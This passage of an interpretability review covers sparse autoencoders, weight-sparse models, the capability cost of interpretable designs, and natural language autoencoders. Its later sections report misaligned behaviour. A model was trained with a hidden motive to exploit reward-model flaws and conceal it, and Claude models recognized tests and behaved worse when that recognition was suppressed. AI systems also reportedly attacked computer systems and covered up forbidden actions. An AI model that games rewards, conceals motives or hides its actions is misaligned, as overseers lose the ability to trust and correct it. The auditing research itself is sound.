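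This control reversed one conclusion, that pruning makes neurons less specific. The study measured how well the neurons that matter most for a class, such as "American alligator", separate it from other classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original model scored 0.853, the fine-tuned dense copy scored 0.773, and the model with 70 percent of its weights removed scored 0.791. Fine-tuning had therefore caused the drop, and pruning had offset part of it.

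To compare circuits, the study used mean ablation, limited the rescaling that Drori had found, and trimmed each circuit until they all reproduced their models' decisions equally well. Circuits in the original model contained 15 percent of its nodes on average. Fine-tuning alone raised that share by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning raised it by another 0.58. The pruned model's circuits had about a third as many weights, but only because the whole model had fewer. Without the limit on rescaling, they could appear to have fewer nodes as well.

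The dense model's circuits passed a good test of whether they contain what the model depends on. The study pruned 70 percent of the weights without fine-tuning, then restored only the weights inside one class's circuit. Repeating this for 100 classes undid 93 percent of the total damage, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42 percent. But a circuit with 15 percent of this model's nodes would have about 11,000, far more than anyone could read.

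### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid the pruning search by switching off a single weight and leaving the rest of the model intact. They find the tokens where the predictions change most and have a language model write rules for when the weight matters. A rule might cover any letter that follows a quotation mark. They then restore the weight only where the rule applies.

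Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0002. The rule has then recovered 80 percent of the effect. Restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply should recover almost none of it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim require at least 75 percent recovery in the first test and at most 25 percent in the second, so this rule would pass if the second test recovered 10 percent. They also reject rules that apply to more than half of all tokens, because a rule that always applied would recover the whole effect without explaining anything.

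The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights with a successful rule. The last column includes only weights whose rules reliably passed on ten further samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
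| Pythia 70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Nearly all the apparent successes in the dense models disappear under the strictest test, but close to half of those in the sparse models remain. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects have a reliable rule. These results are better evidence for weight sparsity than small circuits are, because the test covers the model's general training text and no search can rearrange the computation.

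Most nonzero weights in the sparse models have no reliable rule, and the experiment covers only MLP weights. A rule describes when a weight matters, but not what it contributes or how it works with other weights.

### Large connections that do nothing useful

The connections between features can mislead even when the features are readable. Until recently, researchers had clearly shown interference weights, the accidental connections between overlapping features, only in toy models. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) found them in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text and code. Turner, Wu and Batson multiplied the matrices that write to the residual stream by those that read from it, which gave a "virtual weight" for the direct effect of each token, position or transcoder feature on another unit or on the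 output. This expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

The model's largest weights do not always show what it predicts. For example, it can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which the token "E" follows "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" to any next token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Any effect this weight has on a prediction makes the prediction worse. It does little harm only because other parts of the model lower the score of "utions".

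Turner's group therefore measured how much each weight changes the output (its effectiveness) and whether that change reduces the loss (its helpfulness). The vast majority of the most effective weights were helpful. Removing the least effective 70 percent raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, but left about 99 million weights, 34 times as many as the original model has parameters. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights helped at least slightly on average. So removing interference is not enough to make even this tiny model readable, and the group thinks the next step is to find better units.

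This also affects the case for neurons. The connection from "IN" to "utions" involves only tokens, so it can't be a transcoder error. Neurons also interact through the residual stream, and clear descriptions of two neurons wouldn't show whether a large weight between them matters.

### Tests that could settle the question

For SAEs, the cleanest test uses a model whose units researchers already know, such as the Sparse Transformer. An SAE with the right size and sparsity failed to recover that model's units. If an SAE design recovered them, found the same latents in every run and clearly beat the frozen baselines, that would be strong evidence that its latents reflect what the model computes. In an ordinary model, researchers could change the activations along one latent's direction, without replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction, and check whether the latent's description predicts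 the effect on new text better than a description of a random direction does.

For weight-sparse models, Drori proposes repeating OpenAI's main comparison with a pruning method that passes a good faithfulness test. If the sparse models' circuits remain much smaller than the dense models' under adversarial ablation or causal scrubbing, the advantage is real. If they grow to thousands of nodes, sparse weights would make single connections easier to read without making whole behaviours readable. Models with labelled concepts should instead be tested on texts that separate a concept from what usually appears with it. For example, a "sports" concept should respond equally to the same match report whether the players are men or women.

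Researchers should test neuron circuits with the same adversarial ablation. Arora's group evaluated its circuits on new sentences, but they were of the same types as the sentences it used to choose the circuits. A harder test would be to choose the neurons using one kind of prompt, use their descriptions to predict the model's answers to a new kind, and compare those predictions with predictions made from the prompt alone.

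## How large the capability cost is, and whether it grows with scale

A faithful explanation is of limited use if the model is too weak for anyone to choose, so developers need to know how much performance a readable model would give up and whether the gap would widen as models grow. Researchers report this gap in nats, perplexity, benchmark points or parameters, which are hard to compare. One way to put them on the same scale is to estimate how much extra training compute would make up the lost performance. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares ordinary architectures this way and reports, for example, that one design needed 2.2 times the compute to match another's loss.

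### Converting a higher loss into compute

The conversion requires a scaling law for ordinary models. For left-to-right transformers trained on web text, Madsen and colleagues found that the loss L falls with training compute C roughly as:

- L = a × C^(−0.060)

Here a is a constant. If a design raises the loss by a factor r, the compute has to grow by a factor of r^(1/0.060), or about r^16.7, to bring it back down. Offsetting a 1 percent increase in loss therefore takes about 18 percent more compute (1.01^16.7 ≈ 1.18). Offsetting a 5 percent increase takes about 2.3 times as much compute, and a 10 percent increase nearly 5 times. Because the curve is so flat, differences that look negligible in nats can take a lot of compute to offset. In a model with a loss of 2.5 nats, offsetting an extra 0.1 nats takes nearly twice the compute.

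The result is sensitive to the exponent. With −0.070 instead of −0.060, the 5 percent gap would correspond to 2.0 times the compute, and with −0.053 it would correspond to 2.5 times. Exponents vary between architectures, datasets and training recipes, so these conversions are rough.

The simple formula also leaves out the loss floor, the level that no amount of compute can get below because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose this floor is 1.857 nats, the estimate from the same experiments, and closing a 1 percent gap takes 18 percent more compute when the loss is 3 nats. If the scaling law levels off at that floor, closing a 1 percent gap at 2.2 nats would take nearly 50 percent more compute. A gap that stays the same in percentage terms can therefore require a larger percentage increase in compute to close as models improve.

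### What the GPT-4 autoencoder lost

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE on GPT-4's activations in 2024. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations at one layer, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. With the exponent above, this works out to a loss about 15 percent higher than GPT-4's normal loss, though GPT-4 would have its own scaling law.

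That figure comes from one 2024 SAE at a layer five-sixths of the way through the model, in experiments that used passages of only 64 tokens. It measures how much the explanation leaves out, not the capability cost.

### The designs on one scale

Published results for several other methods allow a similar estimate. The table uses the −0.060 exponent where researchers reported a loss.

| Method | Reported result | Compute needed to make up the loss | What loses performance |
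|---|---|---|---|
| Reading ordinary neurons | Model unchanged | None | Nothing |
| SAE at one layer of GPT-4 | Direct estimate | 10 times | The explanation only |
| Softmax linear units with LayerNorm | Like ordinary models 5% smaller to 5% larger | About the same | The model |
| Sparse attention in OLMo-7B | Loss of 2.29 nats instead of 2.25 | 1.3 times | The model |
| MoE-X, smaller version | Loss 0.06 nats above an ordinary mixture of experts | 1.4 times | The model |
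| Monet | 0.6 to 1.7 points lower on benchmarks | 1.2 to 1.5 times | The model |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Direct estimate | 100 to 1,000 times | The model |

Monet's figure comes from comparing it with ordinary models of several sizes, because no scaling law is available here for benchmark scores. Trained on the same number of tokens, the ordinary models with 1.3 and 3.8 billion parameters averaged 48.4 and 52.0 percent with no examples in the prompt. The largest Monet model scored 51.1 percent, which by interpolation matches an ordinary model with about 2.9 billion parameters. The 3.8-billion-parameter model took about 30 percent more compute than a model of that size would. With five examples in the prompt, the estimate rises to 45 percent. At the middle size both estimates are about 17 percent, and at the smallest they range from 15 to 28 percent. The score differences are too small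 for these estimates to establish a trend with size.

It is unclear whether the multiple for weight-sparse transformers would shrink or grow in a larger model. Gao and colleagues recovered capability by making the models wider, but they held the number of nonzero weights fixed, not the compute. On hardware that multiplies every weight, including the zeros, doubling a model's width roughly quadruples the compute.

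### How a fixed cost differs from a growing one

If an interpretable design and an ordinary one follow scaling laws with the same exponent, and the interpretable model's loss is always 2 percent higher, then by the simple formula it would need about 1.4 times the compute to match the ordinary one at every scale, which a developer could plan for. If the interpretable design had a smaller exponent, the multiple would grow with scale and eventually become prohibitive.

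Scaling exponents differ between architectures. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* cites earlier work in which transformers gained more from added parameters than LSTMs, an older kind of language model, because they made better use of long contexts. It also cites scaling laws in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense transformers grows with the training budget. Whether an interpretable design's capability gap grows with scale therefore depends on the baseline. A design that stayed a fixed distance behind dense transformers would still fall further behind mixture-of-experts models, unless the two could be combined.

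Some interpretable designs have fallen further behind ordinary models as they got larger. This happened with softmax linear units when they were used without the added normalization. The 2026 survey by Gao and colleagues describes another case, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a separate curve for each connection so that people can plot what the connection does. In tests, these networks often needed much more computation, trained less stably and performed worse than ordinary MLPs as the model or its input grew.

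Explaining an ordinary model after training also gets harder as the model grows, although this doesn't affect the model's capability. OpenAI's larger models needed larger SAEs, and the error fell more slowly as those SAEs grew.

### Steerling's scaling experiment

Guide Labs, the company that built concepts into Steerling-8B, ran the most direct test of whether the capability loss grows with scale. Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models, covering left-to-right transformers and diffusion models with and without the concept module. They argue that the module causes a small capability loss that stays fixed as models get larger.

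They chose four compute budgets for each family and trained four to six model sizes at each budget. Larger models got fewer tokens, so that all the runs at one budget used about the same compute. The analysis had three steps:

1. At each budget, they fitted a parabola to the losses of the different model sizes. Its lowest point gives the best size and the best achievable loss.
2. They fitted power laws through the four lowest points. These give the exponents for how the best loss and the best model size change with compute.
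3. They fitted one formula to all the runs in a family, with separate terms for parameters, training tokens and a floor. This gives the floor and an exponent for how the best number of tokens grows with compute.

The table gives the results with 90 percent intervals.

| Family | Loss exponent | Token exponent | Floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 0.445 (0.409 to 0.559) | 1.857 (1.522 to 1.928) |
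| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 0.524 (0.412 to 0.632) | 1.193 (0.490 to 1.587) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 0.481 (0.370 to 0.643) | 2.658 (1.950 to 2.839) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 0.374 (0.204 to 0.548) | 1.942 (0.137 to 2.471) |

The best model size for a compute budget C grew as C^0.528 for left-to-right models without concepts (interval 0.503 to 0.551) and as C^0.621 for those with concepts (0.580 to 0.698). For diffusion models, adding concepts raised the exponent from 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) to 0.686. Absolute losses aren't comparable between left-to-right and diffusion models, because a diffusion model's loss is an estimate of an upper bound. The loss floor for the same diffusion models ranged from 1.9 to 3.4 nats depending on the estimator. Each comparison between models with and without concepts used the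 same method for both.

The compute budgets Madsen's team list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, a factor of about 50, though they describe the experiment as covering three orders of magnitude. The range within each family is smaller, 17-fold for the ordinary models and 31-fold for those with concepts. That is a narrow range for predicting what happens at the scale of current frontier models.

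### Does the offset stay fixed?

Taken literally, the loss exponents imply that the concept models would catch up with ordinary models as compute grows and then overtake them, rather than stay behind by a fixed amount. The left-to-right exponents differ by 0.010, which over a thousandfold increase in compute changes the ratio of the two losses by 7 percent in the concept models' favour. For diffusion models, the difference is 0.019 and the change is 14 percent.

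Madsen and colleagues don't believe that either. They attribute the steeper curves to the concept library, which has 33,732 entries regardless of model size. In the smallest model, which has a 9-million-parameter backbone, the concept module makes up 89 percent of all parameters. By their formula for training compute, it also uses about two-thirds of the compute per token. Its share falls to about a quarter for a backbone of 200 million parameters and 4 percent for one of 5.7 billion. The small concept models therefore have a severe handicap that larger ones mostly lack, which makes the curve look steeper than it would be at larger scales.

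This explanation is convincing, but it also removes the evidence for a fixed offset. The true curve for large concept models must be shallower than the fitted one, but we can't tell from the experiment by how much. It could be parallel to the ordinary curve, or shallower, in which case the penalty would grow with scale. The narrow intervals on the loss exponents don't settle this, because they reflect scatter around the fitted parabolas and not the bias from the library.

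The fitted floors show the same problem. A floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, so it should depend mainly on the text. Adding the module lowered it from 1.857 to 1.193 nats for left-to-right models. If that drop were real, an unlimited concept model would typically give the correct token a probability of 30 percent, compared with 16 percent for an unlimited ordinary model. A module that splits up the final activation has no obvious way to make English twice as predictable. More likely, the handicap of the small models has distorted the formula's estimate of the floor. The data also constrain that estimate poorly, with an interval of 0.137 to 2.471 nats for diffusion models with concepts.

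The training recipe also affected the exponents. For the diffusion models with concepts, Madsen's team found an exponent for model size of 0.574 before the final stage of training, in which the learning rate falls to zero, and 0.686 after it. This was a larger change than adding concepts made to either kind of model. Every model also used the same peak learning rate, which may suit some sizes and families better than others.

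One part of the overhead, the module's share of the parameters, shrinks predictably as models grow. With a fixed concept library, the module's parameters grow in proportion to the model's width, while the backbone's grow with the number of layers and the square of the width, so the module would make up under 1 percent of a frontier model. But Guide Labs hopes to expand the library to millions of concepts. By the same compute formula, a million named concepts in an 8-billion-parameter model would nearly double the compute per token.

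### Predicting the 8-billion-parameter model

Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs, about 250 times the largest budget in the scaling experiment. The formula with a floor predicted a loss of 2.61 nats, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is reasonably accurate for such a long extrapolation, and much closer than the 2.25 predicted by a plain power law. But the 0.11-nat error is about 4 percent of the loss, which is equivalent to roughly a twofold difference in compute at an exponent of −0.060. An uncertainty of that size could easily hide a modest capability cost. The formula's prediction also depends on the implausibly low floor.

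The prediction covers only models with concepts. To measure how much capability the concepts take away at 8 billion parameters, Guide Labs would have needed to compare Steerling with an ordinary diffusion model of the same size, trained on the same data. Pretraining Steerling alone took about 161,000 GPU-hours on 320 Nvidia A100s, which helps explain why there is no such control.

Steerling's training also suggests that results from small experiments may not hold at scale. Its masking schedule, which hid a growing share of the text as training went on, had looked slightly better than uniform masking in a 1-billion-parameter test. In the full run, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, peaked around the midpoint and then fell by about a quarter. Madsen and colleagues attribute the drop to the schedule. They also saw the named and unnamed concepts become entangled late in the run,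 which hadn't happened in the small tests.

They report that interpretability improves with scale, since all four of their metrics improved with compute in the small models. Larger models recognized concepts better, while more training tokens mainly improved the match between a concept's name and the words it makes more likely. So no single split of the compute budget between parameters and tokens was best for every metric.

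Steerling-8B fell short of its predicted scores on two measures. Concept contribution was 0.876 instead of 0.915, and the rating for how well names matched was 3.77 instead of 3.87. The independence loss, where lower is better, was 1.55. A fit based on compute alone had predicted 2.16, but a second fit, which treated parameters and tokens separately and explained more of the variation among the small models, had predicted 0.62. By that second fit, the two kinds of concept overlapped far more than expected.

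### Steerling against other open models

Madsen and colleagues also compare Steerling-8B with six open base models of similar size, each of which they say used roughly 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Steerling-8B averages 51.6 percent over seven benchmarks, 6.2 points (about 11 percent) below the others' average of 57.8 percent. Of the seven benchmarks, the table includes HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), MMLU and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

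| Base model | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 70.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 76.0 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 75.4 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 81.2 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | 70.5 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83.8 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

The gap varies widely between comparison models. Steerling is 23 percent below OLMo 2 but ahead of LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek, which Madsen's team seem to have in mind when they mention models with comparable budgets. It leads those two only because of GSM8K. Without that benchmark, Steerling averages 52.9 percent, LLaMA 2 54.0 and DeepSeek 54.6. Steerling's GSM8K score was only 14 percent until the mid-training stage, which included extra mathematical data, so the lead probably has more to do with the choice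 of data than with the architecture.

The gap is wider after instruction tuning. Steerling averages 33.6 percent on six benchmarks, while five similar models average 45.4 percent, a relative gap of 26 percent. The tuning recipes also differ, so this isn't clear evidence that the concept module makes a model harder to tune.

A model with less training compute should score lower whether or not it is interpretable. At the −0.060 exponent, 16 times the compute would reduce an ordinary model's loss by about 15 percent. The module might therefore account for all of Steerling's gap to its peers or for none of it. The models also differ in data and architecture, and most of their scores come from their developers' own reports, which may use different test settings. The comparison does show that it is possible to train a usable 8-billion-parameter model around named concepts, which earlier work on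 concept bottlenecks had not come close to showing.

### Why interpretability scores don't share a scale

Developers also need to know how much interpretability they would get for the lost performance, which is harder to compare because the measures differ. Researchers score weight-sparse models by the size of their circuits, and Steerling by how much of an output passes through its concepts and how well the concepts' names fit. They usually score neurons and SAE latents by how well a description predicts their activity.

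We can't convert between these measures because they apply to different objects. An ordinary model has no concept module, and therefore no concept contribution, so Guide Labs can't use this metric to show that Steerling is more interpretable than its baseline. Removing the residual would raise the score to a perfect 1 even if the concepts were meaningless. Circuit sizes are just as hard to compare, because a connection in a weight-sparse model is a single number, while a connection between two SAE latents can summarize thousands of weights. A small circuit of latents may therefore leave much more unexplained than a larger circuit of individual weights.

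Gao and colleagues (2024) measured how much performance GPT-2 would lose if it used only the parts that people can explain, a method that could apply more widely. They explained each latent in an SAE with short token patterns, and used the patterns to predict when and how strongly the latent would activate. They then fed the predicted values through the SAE's decoder into GPT-2 and measured its loss. GPT-2 performed better this way than a model that predicts each token only from the one before it, and larger, sparser SAEs gave better results.

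The same test could work for neurons, named concepts or the nodes of a weight-sparse model, and researchers could convert the loss into compute. Suppose an interpretable design needs 1.4 times the compute of an ordinary model to perform as well, and its explanations preserve the performance it would reach with half its compute. The explained part then performs as well as an ordinary model trained with about 36 percent of the original budget (0.5 / 1.4). An ordinary model whose explanations preserve only the performance it would reach with a tenth of its compute would score 10 percent. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to train the designs on the same data and limit the length of the explanations, since a long enough list of patterns could predict any unit without helping a person understand it.

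## Whether a complete decomposition is worth its cost

Scoring designs by how much of a model they explain makes sense only if explaining more is worth the extra effort. Safety researchers often have narrower questions, such as whether a user is asking for something harmful or why a model gave a strange answer. If they can answer these by reading a small part of the model, they may not need a full dictionary of features, a readable architecture or a description of every neuron.

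### Simple probes against autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported testing them on a practical task, detecting harmful requests from the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They compared SAE latents with a linear probe, a weighted sum of an activation's entries. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples, so a probe detects only the concept in the labels.

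The team expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They trained on about 4,000 prompts, with harmful requests from one collection and harmless ones from another. Some harmful requests included a jailbreak, text meant to make the model comply. Other prompts included alarming text as part of an innocent task, such as counting its words. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that hadn't appeared in training.

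The scores are AUROCs, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so chance is 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit the training set. About 20 latents could, and they also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

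Part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded information. When Smith's team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations, AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. This probe therefore misranked roughly one pair of unfamiliar prompts in 20. The team couldn't tell how much of the remaining gap came from badly learned latents. Another possible explanation is that "harmful intent" isn't a combination of a few basic concepts in the model.

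Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion in settings where they expected SAEs to help. SAE probes beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers warn that lower reconstruction error may not make an SAE more useful. Korznikov and colleagues also found that, on artificial data, most SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance but missed nearly all the true features. This is a problem for the cheaper SAE designs, whose inventors judge them largely by reconstruction.

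### Known targets and unknown ones

After these results, DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority and suggested the field had over-invested in it. The main defence of SAEs is that detecting harmful requests was the wrong task for them. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for, while an SAE can find things nobody suspected.

In DeepMind's own experiment, an SAE exposed a flaw in the data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed such differences before comparing the methods, which probably helped the linear probe too. However, Kantamneni's group could find flaws of this kind without an SAE, by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

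Nanda, Engels and colleagues at DeepMind accept the distinction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They call SAEs a powerful tool for discovery, but think that someone with a clear target should build a dataset for that target instead. They propose choosing interpretability projects by their results on practical tasks and trying the simplest methods first.

Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8 percent of cases. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts rather than from an SAE. The researchers had fixed a safety test that wasn't working, even though they understood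 very little of the model.

Nanda and colleagues also doubt the alternatives to SAEs. They acknowledge progress on models built to be interpretable, but see no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for frontier models.

### Translating activations into text

A newer tool offers discovery without a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that compresses an activation into ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

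1. The verbalizer receives a prompt that asks for an explanation, with the activation inserted in place of one token's vector. It writes a few short passages.
2. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one being studied, receives the text and produces an activation.
3. Training compares this activation with the original. The reconstructor learns directly from the squared error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which explanations that lead to a lower error become more likely.

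This objective doesn't require the text to make sense, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente's team therefore starts by fine-tuning both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the passages that produced the activations. To check whether the finished explanations hid information in a code, the team paraphrased them, shuffled their points or translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the information seems to be mostly in the ordinary meaning of the text.

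An NLA's explained variance is about 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. An NLA therefore doesn't give a complete account of even one activation, and many SAEs explain more of the variance.

### What the audits found

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's explanations referred to Russian well before the answer began, and before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples but left the answers in the original language. They then found such examples in the training data, which is good independent confirmation.

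Fraser-Taliente's team also ran a controlled test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Its training included invented documents about flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit these flaws and hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor then had to find the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time with other tools. The SAE had latents for individual habits, but the auditors didn't find the motive among them.

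The comparison favours the NLA in one respect. Its verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented documents, whereas the SAE started with none. An explanation that mentions the documents may therefore reflect the verbalizer's weights as well as the activation. An auditor can still use the explanation as a clue, but it is weaker evidence about what the activation contained.

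NLAs also produced signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognized tests without saying so. In a blackmail scenario, one explanation read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Such signs appeared on 26 percent of problems from a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations with Claude. These rates are useful mainly for comparison, because the team read 50 random tokens per transcript and counted any sign at all.

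### The price of a readable explanation

The table gives the estimated work needed to read one activation in a model with 27 billion parameters and a residual stream 5,120 entries wide. The NLA figure covers a 500-token explanation and excludes the reconstructor.

| Tool | Multiplications | Labelled examples needed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 5,120 | Yes | A score for one concept |
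| SAE with 82,000 latents | About 420 million | No | A list of active latents to interpret |
| NLA | About 13.5 trillion | No | Text that may contain false claims |

The NLA needs about 32,000 times as much computation as the SAE. Fraser-Taliente's team considers it impractical to use an NLA to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, or to monitor a whole training run. Training an NLA also takes a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning for one on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. The SAE mentioned earlier, for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, took about 18 GPU-hours, though Llama 3.1 8B is less than a third the size of Gemma 3 27B.

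Fluent explanations can also be wrong, which is a more serious worry. For a prompt about a man and a carrot, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. False claims remained about as common throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

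Researchers can check a verbalizer's claims about a prompt by reading the prompt, but they have no such check for its claims about the model's reasoning. Because the verbalizer is a full language model, it could infer plausible details that aren't in the activation. SAEs and probes have less capacity to do this, although their latents and directions can mislead in other ways, as the faithfulness tests showed.

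Interventions provide some evidence. The carrot prompt was the first line of a couplet, and the NLA's explanation suggested that the model had already chosen "rabbit" as the next rhyme. The researchers edited the explanation to refer to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's real activation. The model then changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. In another test, changing "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation made the model more likely to choose odd numbers instead of even ones. This is stronger evidence because the edit changed the reason for the choice rather than naming the desired answer.

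Even an accurate explanation describes what an activation contains but not how the model computed it. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a "natural language transcoder" that would describe the change between two layers instead.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team will monitor models for misaligned reasoning that they don't write down, investigate the causes of unwanted behaviour, and continue some basic research on how models reason and generalize.

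Lindsey's reasons are largely about urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to know what led to those actions.

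A complete account of a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, while translating activations into text is making progress. Anthropic already uses such tools as the basis for monitors in production, but Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The decision shows where one well-funded team expects quicker results, but it is weaker evidence about whether full decomposition could eventually work.

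### What a partial reading can miss

Supporters of full decomposition reply that partial readings can reveal a problem but can't show that nothing was missed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. For example, a probe that finds no harmful intent may have missed a kind that wasn't labeled in its training data.

The NLA experiments show this problem clearly. In the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 openly stated its suspicion of a test more often than the NLA detected it. Sampling partly explains the gap. If a suspicion shows up on 20 of a response's 5,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 has only about an 18 percent chance of including one of them. But the suspicion was also missing from explanations for tokens right next to the model's statement, so reading more tokens might not have been enough. The choice of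 layer mattered too. The Haiku model's planted motive appeared in explanations from NLAs trained on a layer just before the middle, but not from those trained on one two-thirds of the way through.

A success rate of 15 percent also makes a clean audit nearly uninformative. If an auditor initially puts the chance that a model has a hidden motive at 50 percent, and the audit never raises a false alarm, finding nothing would lower that estimate only to 46 percent. Repeating the audit would help less than expected if the tool keeps missing the same things.

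Some critics also object to judging research by short-term results. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that improving a metric tends to displace the goal of understanding the model. A comment on the DeepMind post adds that researchers can rarely foresee how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. Cammarata, who now claims to understand most of an improved InceptionV1, thinks the prospects for understanding whole networks are much better than the field believed, and proposes using AI agents to run large-scale experiments on the neurons and circuits of other networks.

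Nanda, a DeepMind researcher, is less hopeful. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead, and that he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Supporters of decomposition also face a logical problem, because a nearly complete decomposition can still miss the one thing that matters. In DeepMind's experiment, the SAE reconstructions looked almost lossless on familiar prompts but failed noticeably on unfamiliar ones. To rule out a hidden motive, researchers would have to show that whatever their decomposition leaves out is too small to contain one, which a low average error doesn't establish.
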